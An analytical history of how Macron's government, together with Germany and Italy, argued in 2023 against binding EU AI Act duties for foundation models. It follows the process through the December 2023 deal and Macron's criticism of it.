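# How Macron's government argued against binding EU rules for foundation models in 2023

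## The draft AI Act and France's objections up to October 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021, and the Union adopted it in 2024. For much of 2023 the negotiators argued about foundation models, which the first draft had not mentioned. President Emmanuel Macron's government opposed binding duties on the companies that develop these models. It wanted the law to govern how people use AI, and it feared that early rules would leave Europe regulating technology built elsewhere.

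A foundation model is a model that a developer trains on large and varied data and that many others can adapt to their own tasks. GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, is the usual example. The same model can draft a letter, write computer code or, inside another company's product, rank job applicants. Its developer cannot list all its uses in advance, so foundation models did not fit well into the law the Commission had drafted.

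### A law sorted by use

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal, explains that the Commission's draft set rules according to four levels of risk. The law would ban uses in the highest level, such as social scoring by governments. For high-risk uses, for instance in hiring, credit or policing, the provider would have to manage risks, document the system and have it assessed before sale. A third group, including chatbots, would face only disclosure requirements. Everything else, which is most software, would face no new obligations.

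A foundation model does not fit any of these risk levels until somebody gives it a purpose. Lawmakers could wait until then and put all the duties on the company that builds the hiring tool, but that company did not choose the training data and may be unable to inspect the model. They could also put duties on the model's developer, who knows the model but may never learn that the hiring tool exists. Most of the 2023 dispute was about how to divide the duties between these two companies.

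### Who had to agree

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve a law of this kind. To settle their differences, they meet with the Commission in trilogues, which the law firm Kramer Levin describes as informal meetings. Spain held the Council's rotating six-month presidency in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated for all the governments.

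The Council decides on such laws by qualified majority. A text passes if at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of the 27) vote for it and those states hold at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four or more states that together hold more than 35 percent of the population can therefore block it. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

In 2023 Germany had about 19 percent of the EU's population, France 15 and Italy 13. France and Germany together had roughly 34 percent, just short of the share needed to block the AI Act. With Italy they had 47 percent, well above that share, but the three could not formally block the Act without a fourth government, which could be any other member state, even one as small as Malta.

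Large states also have influence well before a vote. The presidency negotiates on a mandate from the member states' ambassadors and must ask them to revise it when it wants to make a concession. In a note of 17 October 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), the Spanish presidency reported that it had obtained a revised mandate on 29 September and asked the ambassadors for early views on foundation models. Objectors also benefited from the timing, because European elections were due in June 2024 and a long delay could have left the law to a new Parliament.

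### How the models got into the text

The first attempt to deal with general models would have pleased the French government of 2023. In late 2021, the Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a that kept general-purpose AI as such outside the Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Duties would arise only when someone sold or used it for a specific application that the Act covered.

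France moved the Council away from this during its presidency in the first half of 2022, when the Council's text gained certain obligations for general-purpose AI that might serve as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The Czech presidency that followed went further and proposed that such AI should meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. The Council, including France, unanimously adopted its negotiating position, with these provisions in an Article 4b, on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

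The Parliament took another route, adding the term "foundation model" to the text along with a new Article 28b, which applied to every such model whatever its level of risk. Its committees for the internal market and for civil liberties prepared a joint report. Madiega's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023) introduced the report to members before the plenary debate. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

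Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, set out most of the article's duties from the version that the committees had agreed on 11 May. They applied before a model reached the market, whether the provider offered it alone, built it into a product or released it under an open-source licence. The provider had to:

1. show through design, testing and analysis that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law (paragraph 2(a));
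2. apply data governance, which included examining whether the sources were suitable and whether they carried biases (2(b));
3. achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity (2(c));
4. follow sustainability standards, for example on energy use (2(d));
5. write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for companies building on the model (2(e));
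6. set up a quality management system (2(f));
7. register the model in an EU database (2(g));
8. keep the technical documentation at the disposal of national authorities for ten years (paragraph 3).

Providers of models for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, had three further duties:

9. make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system (4(a));
10. build in adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law (4(b));
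11. publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data (4(c)).

Registration required only a form, and serious developers write documentation anyway, so these duties were light. The cost of the first and third duties was much harder to estimate, because nobody had settled what "appropriate" meant for a model with no fixed purpose. The law firm Fieldfisher called the definitions and obligations "pretty vague" and the documentation load extremely extensive. A large American company could more easily hire people to deal with that uncertainty than a new European one could, and Article 28b made no allowance for the difference.

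The Council's Article 4b and the Parliament's Article 28b applied at different stages. The presidency compared them in a later note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November 2023. Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that might be used in a high-risk setting, and left the Commission to adjust the requirements later. Article 28b applied to the model before it was built into a system, and its requirements were set in the law itself. The presidency thought that the same concerns motivated both.

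### The first French objections

Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs, spoke for the government on most of these questions. In the spring of 2023 he had no apparent objection to the AI Act. Techzine's *French Digital Minister* reported that he opposed a ban on ChatGPT like Italy's, although he thought the service broke EU privacy law. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* of 5 April 2023 records his replies to the Socialist deputy Hervé Saulignac, who had put a question on AI to Bruno Le Maire, the minister for industrial and digital sovereignty, and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Barrot said Europe would soon be the first democracy with a framework for AI. He said it would specify which uses of AI were forbidden, which required transparency and audits, and which were unrestricted, but he did not mention models.

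By June Barrot's tone had changed. In remarks to Politico that the trade site AI Business, in *France*, relayed shortly before the Parliament's vote, he called the Parliament's position "excessive". He said Europe had "a pressing obligation to develop generative AI models" of its own, so as not to depend on foreign ones for decades. Yet he also complained that the Act did too little on intellectual property, disinformation and privacy. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was blunter and said that the Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits the emergence of European" language models. Nothing in the list above is a prohibition, so his claim is hard to support unless the cost of compliance would be ruinous, and he gave no figure for that cost in the remark.

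Barrot used almost the same words in the Assembly. Answering Jean-François Portarrieu in a second exchange titled *Intelligence artificielle*, in the Assemblée nationale's record of 7 June, he spoke of an "ardente obligation" to see generative models develop in France and Europe within months. He ruled out leaving the technology to powerful private interests on which Europe would come to depend. On regulation, he said only that he, the prime minister and the economy minister were seeking a fair balance between protecting citizens and encouraging innovation. Barrot also gave a third reply, in the Assemblée nationale's *Mise en œuvre des mesures annoncées à VivaTech* of 21 June, where he said that France must master AI at all costs but did not mention the EU rules.

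Macron spoke on 14 June, the day of the Parliament's vote, at VivaTech, the annual technology fair in Paris. He was answering a question from Arthur Mensch, head of the start-up Mistral AI, whose lobbying would matter later in the year. Mensch accepted that regulation was necessary but, given the Parliament's discussions so far, saw "a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation", according to French Tech Journal's *Macron Explains France's AI Strategy At Viva Tech* (2023). Mistral was four weeks old and had just raised $113 million without a product, according to Vanham and Gordon's *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (2023).

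Most of what survives in English of Macron's sixteen-minute answer concerns money ("We're going to invest like crazy"), and the French government's *Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent de la France* (2023) announced €500 million to strengthen national centres of AI research and training. Macron also made two criticisms of the law, reported in the Associated Press article *France's Macron wants to boost AI* (Corbet, 2023). He said that by the time the rules were released, "we'll have regulated on presuppositions and knowledge that are almost already obsolete", and he was "very cautious" about making rules "too rigid". Yet he also complained that "we're regulating too slowly", so he was not simply asking for delay.

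Macron also criticised the idea of regulating before investing. In Kramer Levin's account, his "worst-case scenario" was a Europe that invested much less than the United States and China, failed to create leading companies and then decided "to start with regulation". He wanted France to take part in regulation "with the broadest possible scope", adding, "The tighter the scope, the more rigidity we create for innovation." Scope here probably means the number of countries taking part, since Corbet reports that Macron called the same day for talks including Britain and the United States. None of these remarks mentions Article 28b or distinguishes models from their uses. They would apply to almost any early AI law, including the one his government had voted for six months before.

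Barrot stated the precise objection the next day, on the same stage, in the VivaTech session *Digital Sovereignty*. He began with what France liked about the Act, saying that common rules would give start-ups a single European market and that the Act would settle who was liable when AI in a car or a hospital did harm. Without that clarity, he argued, people would hesitate to adopt the technology. He said developers should document and audit their systems for sensitive uses, but should face no special constraint for a video game, "because there is no life at risk". He called this part of the Act "great".

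He then said the Parliament wanted to put generative models under the same constraints as AI for the most sensitive uses, whatever their final use. "To us, it is going too far", he said, because it would slow the development of such models in Europe over the next few months. France would "push back in the negotiation".

France accepted an AI law, including audits and liability for risky uses, but resisted duties that attached to a model before anyone had chosen a use for it. That position was coherent, but Barrot overstated the contrast between the Parliament's and the Council's texts. The Parliament's Article 28b gave foundation models their own list of duties and did not class them as high-risk systems. The Council's position, which he presented as regulating only uses, already placed obligations on general-purpose systems because of what someone might do with them, an approach that France's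 own presidency had begun. He could fairly say that the Council's duties depended on a possible high-risk use, while the Parliament's did not.

### Rome, 30 October 2023

The first trilogue took place on the evening of the Parliament's vote, and the meetings in July and early October dealt mostly with less controversial parts of the law. The French government set up an expert commission on AI in September. The negotiators discussed foundation models on 24 October, and according to Taylor Wessing, a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models seemed close.

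Six days later Le Maire met his German and Italian counterparts, Robert Habeck and Adolfo Urso, and industry representatives in Rome. The Italian Embassy in Paris reproduced the ministers' joint communiqué in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*. They wanted the EU to place AI "at the core of its industrial policy". Agence Europe also highlighted this demand in *Italy, Germany and France want to put artificial intelligence at heart*. The ministers asked for less red tape, simpler procedures for cross-border projects and more venture capital. They welcomed the progress of the AI Act and repeated their commitment to an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach".

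Le Maire talked mainly about investment. "Europe currently invests ten times less than the United States", he told the press, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula, *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023). He put the previous year's investment at €50 billion for the United States, €10 billion for China and €5 billion for the EU. This gap existed before any AI Act applied, so it supports France's argument about investment but is little evidence of the effect of regulation. In the communiqué, he even expected the coming law to ensure "that the risks are mitigated".

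Habeck's statement came closest to Barrot's June argument. The German minister said that he was closely aligned with his two colleagues on general-purpose AI, and that under a risk-based approach "rules are established where specific risks arise in application". The part of the communiqué that all three ministers endorsed did not go that far, and mentioned foundation models only once, as something Europe should develop with better access to computing power and data.

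## November 2023: the joint paper with Germany and Italy

Eleven days after the Rome meeting, the AI Act negotiations halted over whether to regulate models or only their uses. The negotiators were working from a plan by the Spanish presidency that had already dropped much of Article 28b. The plan's first version, in October, had three tiers. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, describes transparency requirements for all foundation models and additional ones for "very capable" models. Another tier covered general-purpose systems "at scale". Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) recommended rejecting that tier and cautioned against a multi-tier framework in general.

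By November the plan had two tiers of rules for foundation models. According to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023), the text that the presidency presented on 5 November would require every provider to document its model's performance and limits. Every provider would also have to show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits as well. On 7 November the presidency proposed how to enforce these rules. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain duties and could demand access to a model. "High-impact" models would face adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

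The negotiators had not agreed on which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. Kohn and van Neerven expected the stricter duties to fall mainly on the leading providers, most of them outside Europe.

### The walkout and Macron's message

On Friday 10 November the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting together because the Spanish presidency had no clear negotiating mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). France and Germany had asked the presidency to withdraw its approach to foundation models. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that when he left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations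 move forward under pressure*. Kohn and van Neerven date the break to 9 November and trace it to a Council working party where Germany, France and Italy had spoken against any rules for foundation models.

A week later, Macron told a start-up event in Paris by video message that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive" and that the new law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to AFP's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). Unlike in June, he made the specific objection that Barrot had made at VivaTech, and it was now the official position of three governments.

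### What the three governments proposed

France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper on Saturday 18 November, the day after Macron's message, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* was a "non-paper", the Brussels term for an informal text that commits nobody. It is about two pages long and opens by welcoming the Act and the Spanish search for a compromise.

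The governments then set out their main premise, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They asked for a distinction between models (such as GPT-4) and general-purpose AI systems (such as ChatGPT). They argued that the law should apply to systems because the "inherent risks" lie in the application. They offered no example or evidence for this claim, although the rest of the paper depends on it.

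For foundation models, the three governments opposed "un-tested norms" and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. The codes could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among seven large economies, and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act, which only encouraged companies to adopt voluntary codes. The objection to untested norms has some force, since no regulator had applied duties like those in Article 28b. But the same objection would apply to the first law on any new technology, and nobody had tested the codes either.

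A single sentence opposed "a two-tier approach for foundation models", without giving a reason.

The compulsory element was the model card. Each developer would have to write one for each foundation model and make it available. It would explain how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are, following the best practice of developers. The governments listed some examples:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
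- the intended use and potential limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks, to assess security.

The three governments did not say how much a developer had to disclose, only that the model cards must address "some level of transparency and security". Their first example, the number of parameters, went further than the market leader's practice, since OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4.

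The paper suggested that an AI governance body could help write guidelines and check model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make any suspected violation public. That publicity would have been the only penalty at first, because the governments wanted no sanctions until after an observation period, whose length the paper left open. Later sanctions would apply only to repeated breaches of transparency requirements that the developer had failed to correct, and would first require an analysis and an impact assessment. A developer that openly described an unsafe model on its card would therefore have been unlikely to face sanctions.

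The joint paper does not say why it rejects two tiers, but press coverage did. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, citing Reuters, explains that an earlier proposal would have made the code binding only on major providers, mostly American. The three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less and buy less from them. This is a reasonable commercial worry, but it assumes that binding rules make a product more attractive. If they do, strict rules should also have helped European developers, and the governments were arguing the opposite.

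### Two developers under three sets of rules

Suppose a start-up with ten employees releases a small language model that anyone can download and modify, and a large laboratory releases a model comparable to GPT-4. The table shows each developer's main duties.

| Rules | Start-up with a small open model | Laboratory with a GPT-4-class model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 28b | All eleven duties, including risk reduction, quality management and registration | The same eleven duties |
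| Two-tier plan | Documentation of performance and limits; proof of copyright compliance | The same, plus registration, a systemic-risk assessment, adversarial evaluations and audits |
| Joint paper | A model card, with no sanctions at first | A model card, with no sanctions at first |

France had a good case against Article 28b where start-ups were concerned, because a start-up would have had to meet every requirement in it for a model that might have a few hundred users. The two-tier plan had already removed most of that burden. The joint paper would still have required a start-up to describe its model's performance and limits, so the start-up would have avoided only having to prove copyright compliance and the risk of a penalty.

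The laboratory would have gained far more, because it would have escaped the risk assessment, outside scrutiny and registration. In 2023 the laboratories at that level were American. On this comparison, a government that wanted to help small European developers catch up should have preferred a two-tier system to the joint paper.

France's position makes more sense if its officials expected a French company to reach the upper tier soon. That company would have had to raise money without knowing where the threshold would lie, because it could not have found out until 18 months after the law took effect. This argument does not appear in the joint paper.

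### Models and the C language

Arthur Mensch of Mistral argued against regulating models in a statement that Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November. He called a foundation model an engine "devoid of usage" and compared it with the programming language C. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware", he wrote. Instead, he said, governments ban the malware and strengthen networks. He thought language models were simply a more abstract way of programming computers, and that "nothing in their behaviour" justified a new framework.

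The comparison works for misuse, since someone who writes a virus in C is responsible for it, and so is someone who uses a model to write one. It works less well for faults that no user intends. C has a published specification, and a programmer whose program fails can usually find the faulty line. A model's behaviour comes from its training, and no specification describes it. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe et al., 2023), an open letter by fourteen specialists published in Le Monde on 27 November, says that foundation models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers do not understand exactly how they work. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model may discover that the tool treats some applicants unfairly, but be unable to find out why or fix it.

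A company that downloads an open model, as Mistral's early ones were, can test it at length and retrain it on its own data, while a customer who reaches a closed model over the internet can do much less. Either one may know little about the original training data, which only the developer can describe. This is a reason to require documentation from developers, and the model cards proposed in the joint paper would have provided some of it. It is a weaker reason for the risk-reduction duties in Article 28b, which assume that the developer can foresee how the model will be used.

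Cédric O, the former digital minister, gave a fuller version of Mensch's argument in May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), he objected to regulating models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of whether they were used to study clouds, develop medicines or recommend cat videos. He said he would accept very strong obligations for risky fields, or for companies with so many users that society depends on them. He also borrowed a comparison with hammers, which are legal even though hitting people with them is not. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where it strikes.

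O's alternative criterion, the number of users, is easier to defend than the joint paper's flat rejection of tiers. It would exempt a small laboratory and still cover ChatGPT. But it would not cover a model that few people had used yet, even if it had a dangerous capability, which was the risk that worried advocates of testing before release.

### Who bears the cost

The industrial argument was that rules would slow European developers just as they were catching up. Kohn and van Neerven report that Aleph Alpha and Mistral feared a massive disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. Mensch still held this view in 2026, testifying in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* that regulation favours big companies because only they can absorb the extra cost. Mistral had a compliance team of five, which he called manageable for a company of 1,000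 people, but he thought the same rules would frighten a new founder. The team also handled data protection and copyright, so its size doesn't show how many people the AI Act alone requires.

Critics replied that exempting developers would shift the cost to the companies using their models. Bengio and colleagues called it neither fair nor desirable to put the burden almost entirely on these companies. French and European manufacturers had built their reputation on controlling critical functions, in aircraft for example, and could be held solely responsible for the faults of a model they had bought. The signatories shared the governments' assumption about customers but drew the opposite conclusion. They thought European developers would benefit from compliance because it would serve as a label of trust.

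Bareis (2023) objected more strongly in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, arguing that the joint paper moved "all compliance and liability costs" from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. He also reasonably asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement. But he overstated his case, because the governments did foresee a body that might check the cards, and the cards would have given downstream firms some of the information they needed. He also exaggerated Mistral's resources by counting the seven-month-old start-up among the companies that "hold the necessary infrastructure".

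The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications. It also opposed tiers based on the amount of computation behind a model. But it warned that the companies deploying foundation models, which outnumber the developers and are often small, face a liability risk "that they cannot adequately manage" without enough documentation. They might then buy fewer models, or buy only from developers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal costs. In that case the exemption would strengthen the large American companies. The association therefore wanted clearly defined minimum requirements for a clearly defined set of developers, which is more than the joint paper offered.

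Stanford's centre for research on foundation models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) took a similar view. It called it "myopic" to place all burdens on downstream companies, since foundation model developers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts. It supported two tiers of rules, with cheap disclosure duties for ordinary models. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* describes another open letter in favour of the Spanish plan.

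Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted for years to escape accountability. Her examples of harm were mass surveillance, policing, welfare decisions and border control. The joint paper would have left all of these uses of AI under the Act, so they do not show that the law also had to cover foundation models.

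### Mistral and Cédric O

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral, which develops language models, on 28 April 2023, after working for large American companies. Mensch testified that they wanted to counter an emerging oligopoly. Mensch became chief executive, though some accounts wrongly give O that title. According to the career summary that opened O's hearing, he became a cofounder and shareholder in April 2023 through his consulting company, Nopeunteo, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. He had advised Macron on the digital economy and served as digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022. He had therefore held a stake in Mistral for about two months when he attacked the Parliament's text in June 2023.

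Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, criticized O on X at the time, saying that former officeholders should stay out of political activity related to their old portfolio. Meyer (2023) reports the exchange in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* and describes O as leading Mistral's lobbying.

In June 2024 France's transparency authority, the HATVP, confirmed that it had opened a file on Cédric O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). The matter came up again in February 2026, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean Maïa* (2026). The deputy Philippe Latombe mentioned an unnamed former digital minister who had become a shareholder and lobbyist of a well-known French AI company. Maïa, the authority's president, replied that the case raised the question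 of whether the HATVP could enforce the conditions it attaches to such career moves, but he did not say that anyone had broken them.

O answered the charge of inconsistency under oath three months later. He said his positions had not changed "d'un iota" and that the provisions he objected to had entered the text only in September 2023, after he left office. That date is wrong. The Parliament had adopted Article 28b in June, and he had attacked it that month. He was also the digital minister for most of the French presidency that first put duties on general-purpose AI. Those duties depended on how the AI was used, so he can still claim that he opposed only rules on models themselves. Whether his views changed is a separate question from whether a former minister should lobby on his old portfolio.

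Mistral's contacts with the government are easy to document. Macron answered Mensch publicly at VivaTech, and both Mensch and O sat on the expert commission the government set up in September. In November, IAPP reported, France and Germany argued that the proposed rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral.

It is harder to show that Mistral caused the French position. Barrot's change of tone between April and June coincided with both Mistral's founding and the Parliament's adoption of Article 28b, and either would explain it equally well. Kohn and van Neerven write that the three governments acted under pressure from national AI companies, and Meyer infers that France and Germany wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but neither source cites a document or participant confirming this. The idea also predated Mistral, going back to the Slovenian presidency's text. Mistral probably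 made the burden of the rules more concrete for ministers who were already worried about dependence on American technology. In February 2024, after Microsoft invested in Mistral, a finance ministry official denied that France had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf, according to Reuters' *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024).

Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, criticised Mistral openly. At an event held by the newspaper La Tribune in Marseille in late November, he accepted that lobbying was common practice but grouped the company with the American technology giants, according to a second-hand account on the blog of HyScaler, a software vendor. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Thierry Breton* (2026), he said under oath that people who claim America innovates while Europe regulates are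 "idiots utiles" (useful idiots) speaking for the American platforms.

### The deadlock at the end of November

The Parliament reacted angrily to the joint paper. "This is a declaration of war", one of its officials said anonymously in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Voss, a conservative who was not hostile to business, also rejected the proposal. He pointed out that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which was what the Parliament was asking for. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* of 21 November, there was no qualified majority in the Council for statutory rules on foundation models against the three governments.

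The Commission had offered a compromise on 19 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, it replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and made model cards a legal duty. Models that posed a systemic risk, which the Commission would at first measure by computing power, would face additional monitoring. Codes of practice would help companies comply, and the text did not mention sanctions. The compromise would have given France the model cards and codes it wanted but kept the two tiers.

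The negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct if the law also contained basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risks. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. On the same day, six technology and industry groups asked the negotiators for "a process of co-regulation". The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a revised mandate on 1 December, five days before the last planned trilogue.

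## December 2023 to February 2024: the deal, Macron's Toulouse speech and France's assent

The last trilogue began on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December, and the negotiators settled the dispute over foundation models in the first session, which lasted 22 hours. They agreed on the rest of the AI Act shortly before midnight on Friday. Agence Europe counted more than 37 hours of talks and concluded that the Parliament's approach to the models seemed to have prevailed, despite pressure from France, Germany and Italy. But the Parliament had given up a good deal of its June text.

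### What the deal required

The negotiators adopted the Commission's term, "general-purpose AI model", and kept two tiers. Every provider would have to write technical documentation, give information to companies building on its model, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they found, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity and report on energy use.

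The European Parliament announced that the transparency requirements were those it had initially proposed. That is a fair description of the requirements for documentation and a training summary, but for ordinary models the negotiators dropped Article 28b's duties on risk reduction, quality management and registration.

The deal kept the codes that France had wanted, but in a smaller role. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers on the deal, calls them the "central tool" for working out the details of the rules for models with systemic risk. A company that did not sign would have to prove compliance another way.

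| Point | Joint paper | December deal |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the law | Systems only | Systems and models |
| Documentation | A model card under a code of conduct | Legal duty to document the model and inform companies building on it |
| Copyright | No specific duty | A compliance policy and a public summary of training content |
| Tiers | None | Two, with a threshold based on computing power |
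| Safety testing | Results as a suggested entry on the model card | Legal duty for models with systemic risk |
| Codes | The rules themselves | A way to show compliance with the law |
| Sanctions | None until after an observation period | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

France therefore lost on its central demand, that the law should not regulate models, and on its rejection of tiers. It did better on sanctions than the table suggests. According to the European Commission's guidelines on the adopted Act (2025), the duties apply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to impose fines starts a year later. That year resembles the observation period in the joint paper, except that its length is fixed and the duties are already binding.

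The deal also kept most of the relief that the Spanish two-tier plan had offered small developers.

In his *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), Thierry Breton called the result "binding but balanced". He said companies "backed by non-EU countries" had tried to discourage the Commission, and he listed "let developers self-regulate" among their arguments. He did not mention that three EU governments, including that of his own country, France, had proposed something very similar three weeks earlier.

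### The exemption for open models

The negotiators exempted many open-source models from part of the rules. According to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which quotes a Euractiv report, the exemption covered free and open-source models whose parameters are public. Their providers would still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and would not be exempt from the duties for systemic risk.

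The reason for the exemption is that anyone can inspect a model whose parameters and architecture are public, so its developer has less need to document it. The two data-related duties remain because publishing the parameters reveals little about the training data. The European Commission later specified in guidelines that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for access or forbids commercial use, but may sell optional support or premium versions alongside the free model.

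The exemption for open models was probably the most valuable part of the deal for Mistral. Its first model, Mistral 7B, was free to download, and developers had downloaded it a million times, according to *IA : ces champions européens qui s'imposent dans la course* (Mediavilla, 2023). But L'Express (2024) observed in early January that the company seemed to be moving towards open basic models and closed, more powerful ones, and the exemption would not cover the closed ones.

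### Whom the threshold reached

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Agence Europe and *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) both wrongly described this figure as a speed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many business users.

A common approximation gives the total for a language model:

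operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Training a model of 70 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 2 model, on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twelfth of the 10^25 threshold. To reach the threshold, the developer would need to train the same model on about 24 trillion tokens. A model of 7 billion parameters would need ten times as many tokens.

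Few companies had models near the threshold. Deutsch reported that, according to experts, only GPT-4 would automatically exceed it, while the Commission also named Google DeepMind's Gemini as likely to do so. Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who had led the negotiations for the Council, told reporters that Mistral would probably escape the controls for now because it was still in research and development. This was a poor reason, since the research exemption ends when a model reaches the market and Mistral had released one in September. The open-source exemption and the size of Mistral's models would have been better reasons.

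Mistral could not count on staying below the threshold, though. L'Express put the price of a specialised training chip at €20,000 to €40,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's best model of 2023, then 5,000 of them would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about two months. At €30,000 each, the chips would cost €150 million, excluding buildings, electricity and failed attempts, and Mistral had just raised €385 million. French officials who expected a French company to enter the upper tier soon were therefore realistic, even though the December rules hardly affected any French company yet.

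The Commission can raise the threshold as technology changes, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. That month, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Macron's June 2023 warning about rules based on almost obsolete knowledge seems more justified on this point than on most others.

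### Macron in Toulouse

Macron attacked the deal on Monday 11 December, three days after it was struck. UNN's *France plans to accelerate research on natural hydrogen* reports that he was at an Airbus site in Toulouse to mark two years of France 2030, the state's investment plan. French Tech Journal's *French Tech News* (2023) quotes him as saying, "We had a strange week". Mistral had raised almost €400 million, which he called "truly French genius", and Europe had agreed on rules that would regulate foundation models "much more than the others".

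In his best-known remark, reported in Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder* (2023), Macron said Europe could choose to regulate "much faster and much more strongly than our main competitors", but it would then regulate "things that we will no longer produce or invent", which was never a good idea. He described France as probably the leading AI country in continental Europe and close behind Britain, which would not have such rules for foundation models. He said all of them were far behind the Chinese and the Americans.

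In L'Express's French version, Macron said it was a bad idea to want to "beaucoup plus réguler que les autres" (regulate much more than others). This is narrower than the headline of Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says*, which suggests that he rejected the whole law. He even described the European rules as consolidating a French model of regulation before he turned to foundation models.

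Macron also asked for regular evaluation of the law. If Europe lost "leaders or pioneers because of that", he said, it would have to revisit the rules. This demand was more modest than the joint paper's, and sensible for a law about a technology that changes every few months. But he did not say how to tell whether a company had failed because of the AI Act or for lack of money or customers.

### Were the EU's rules the strictest?

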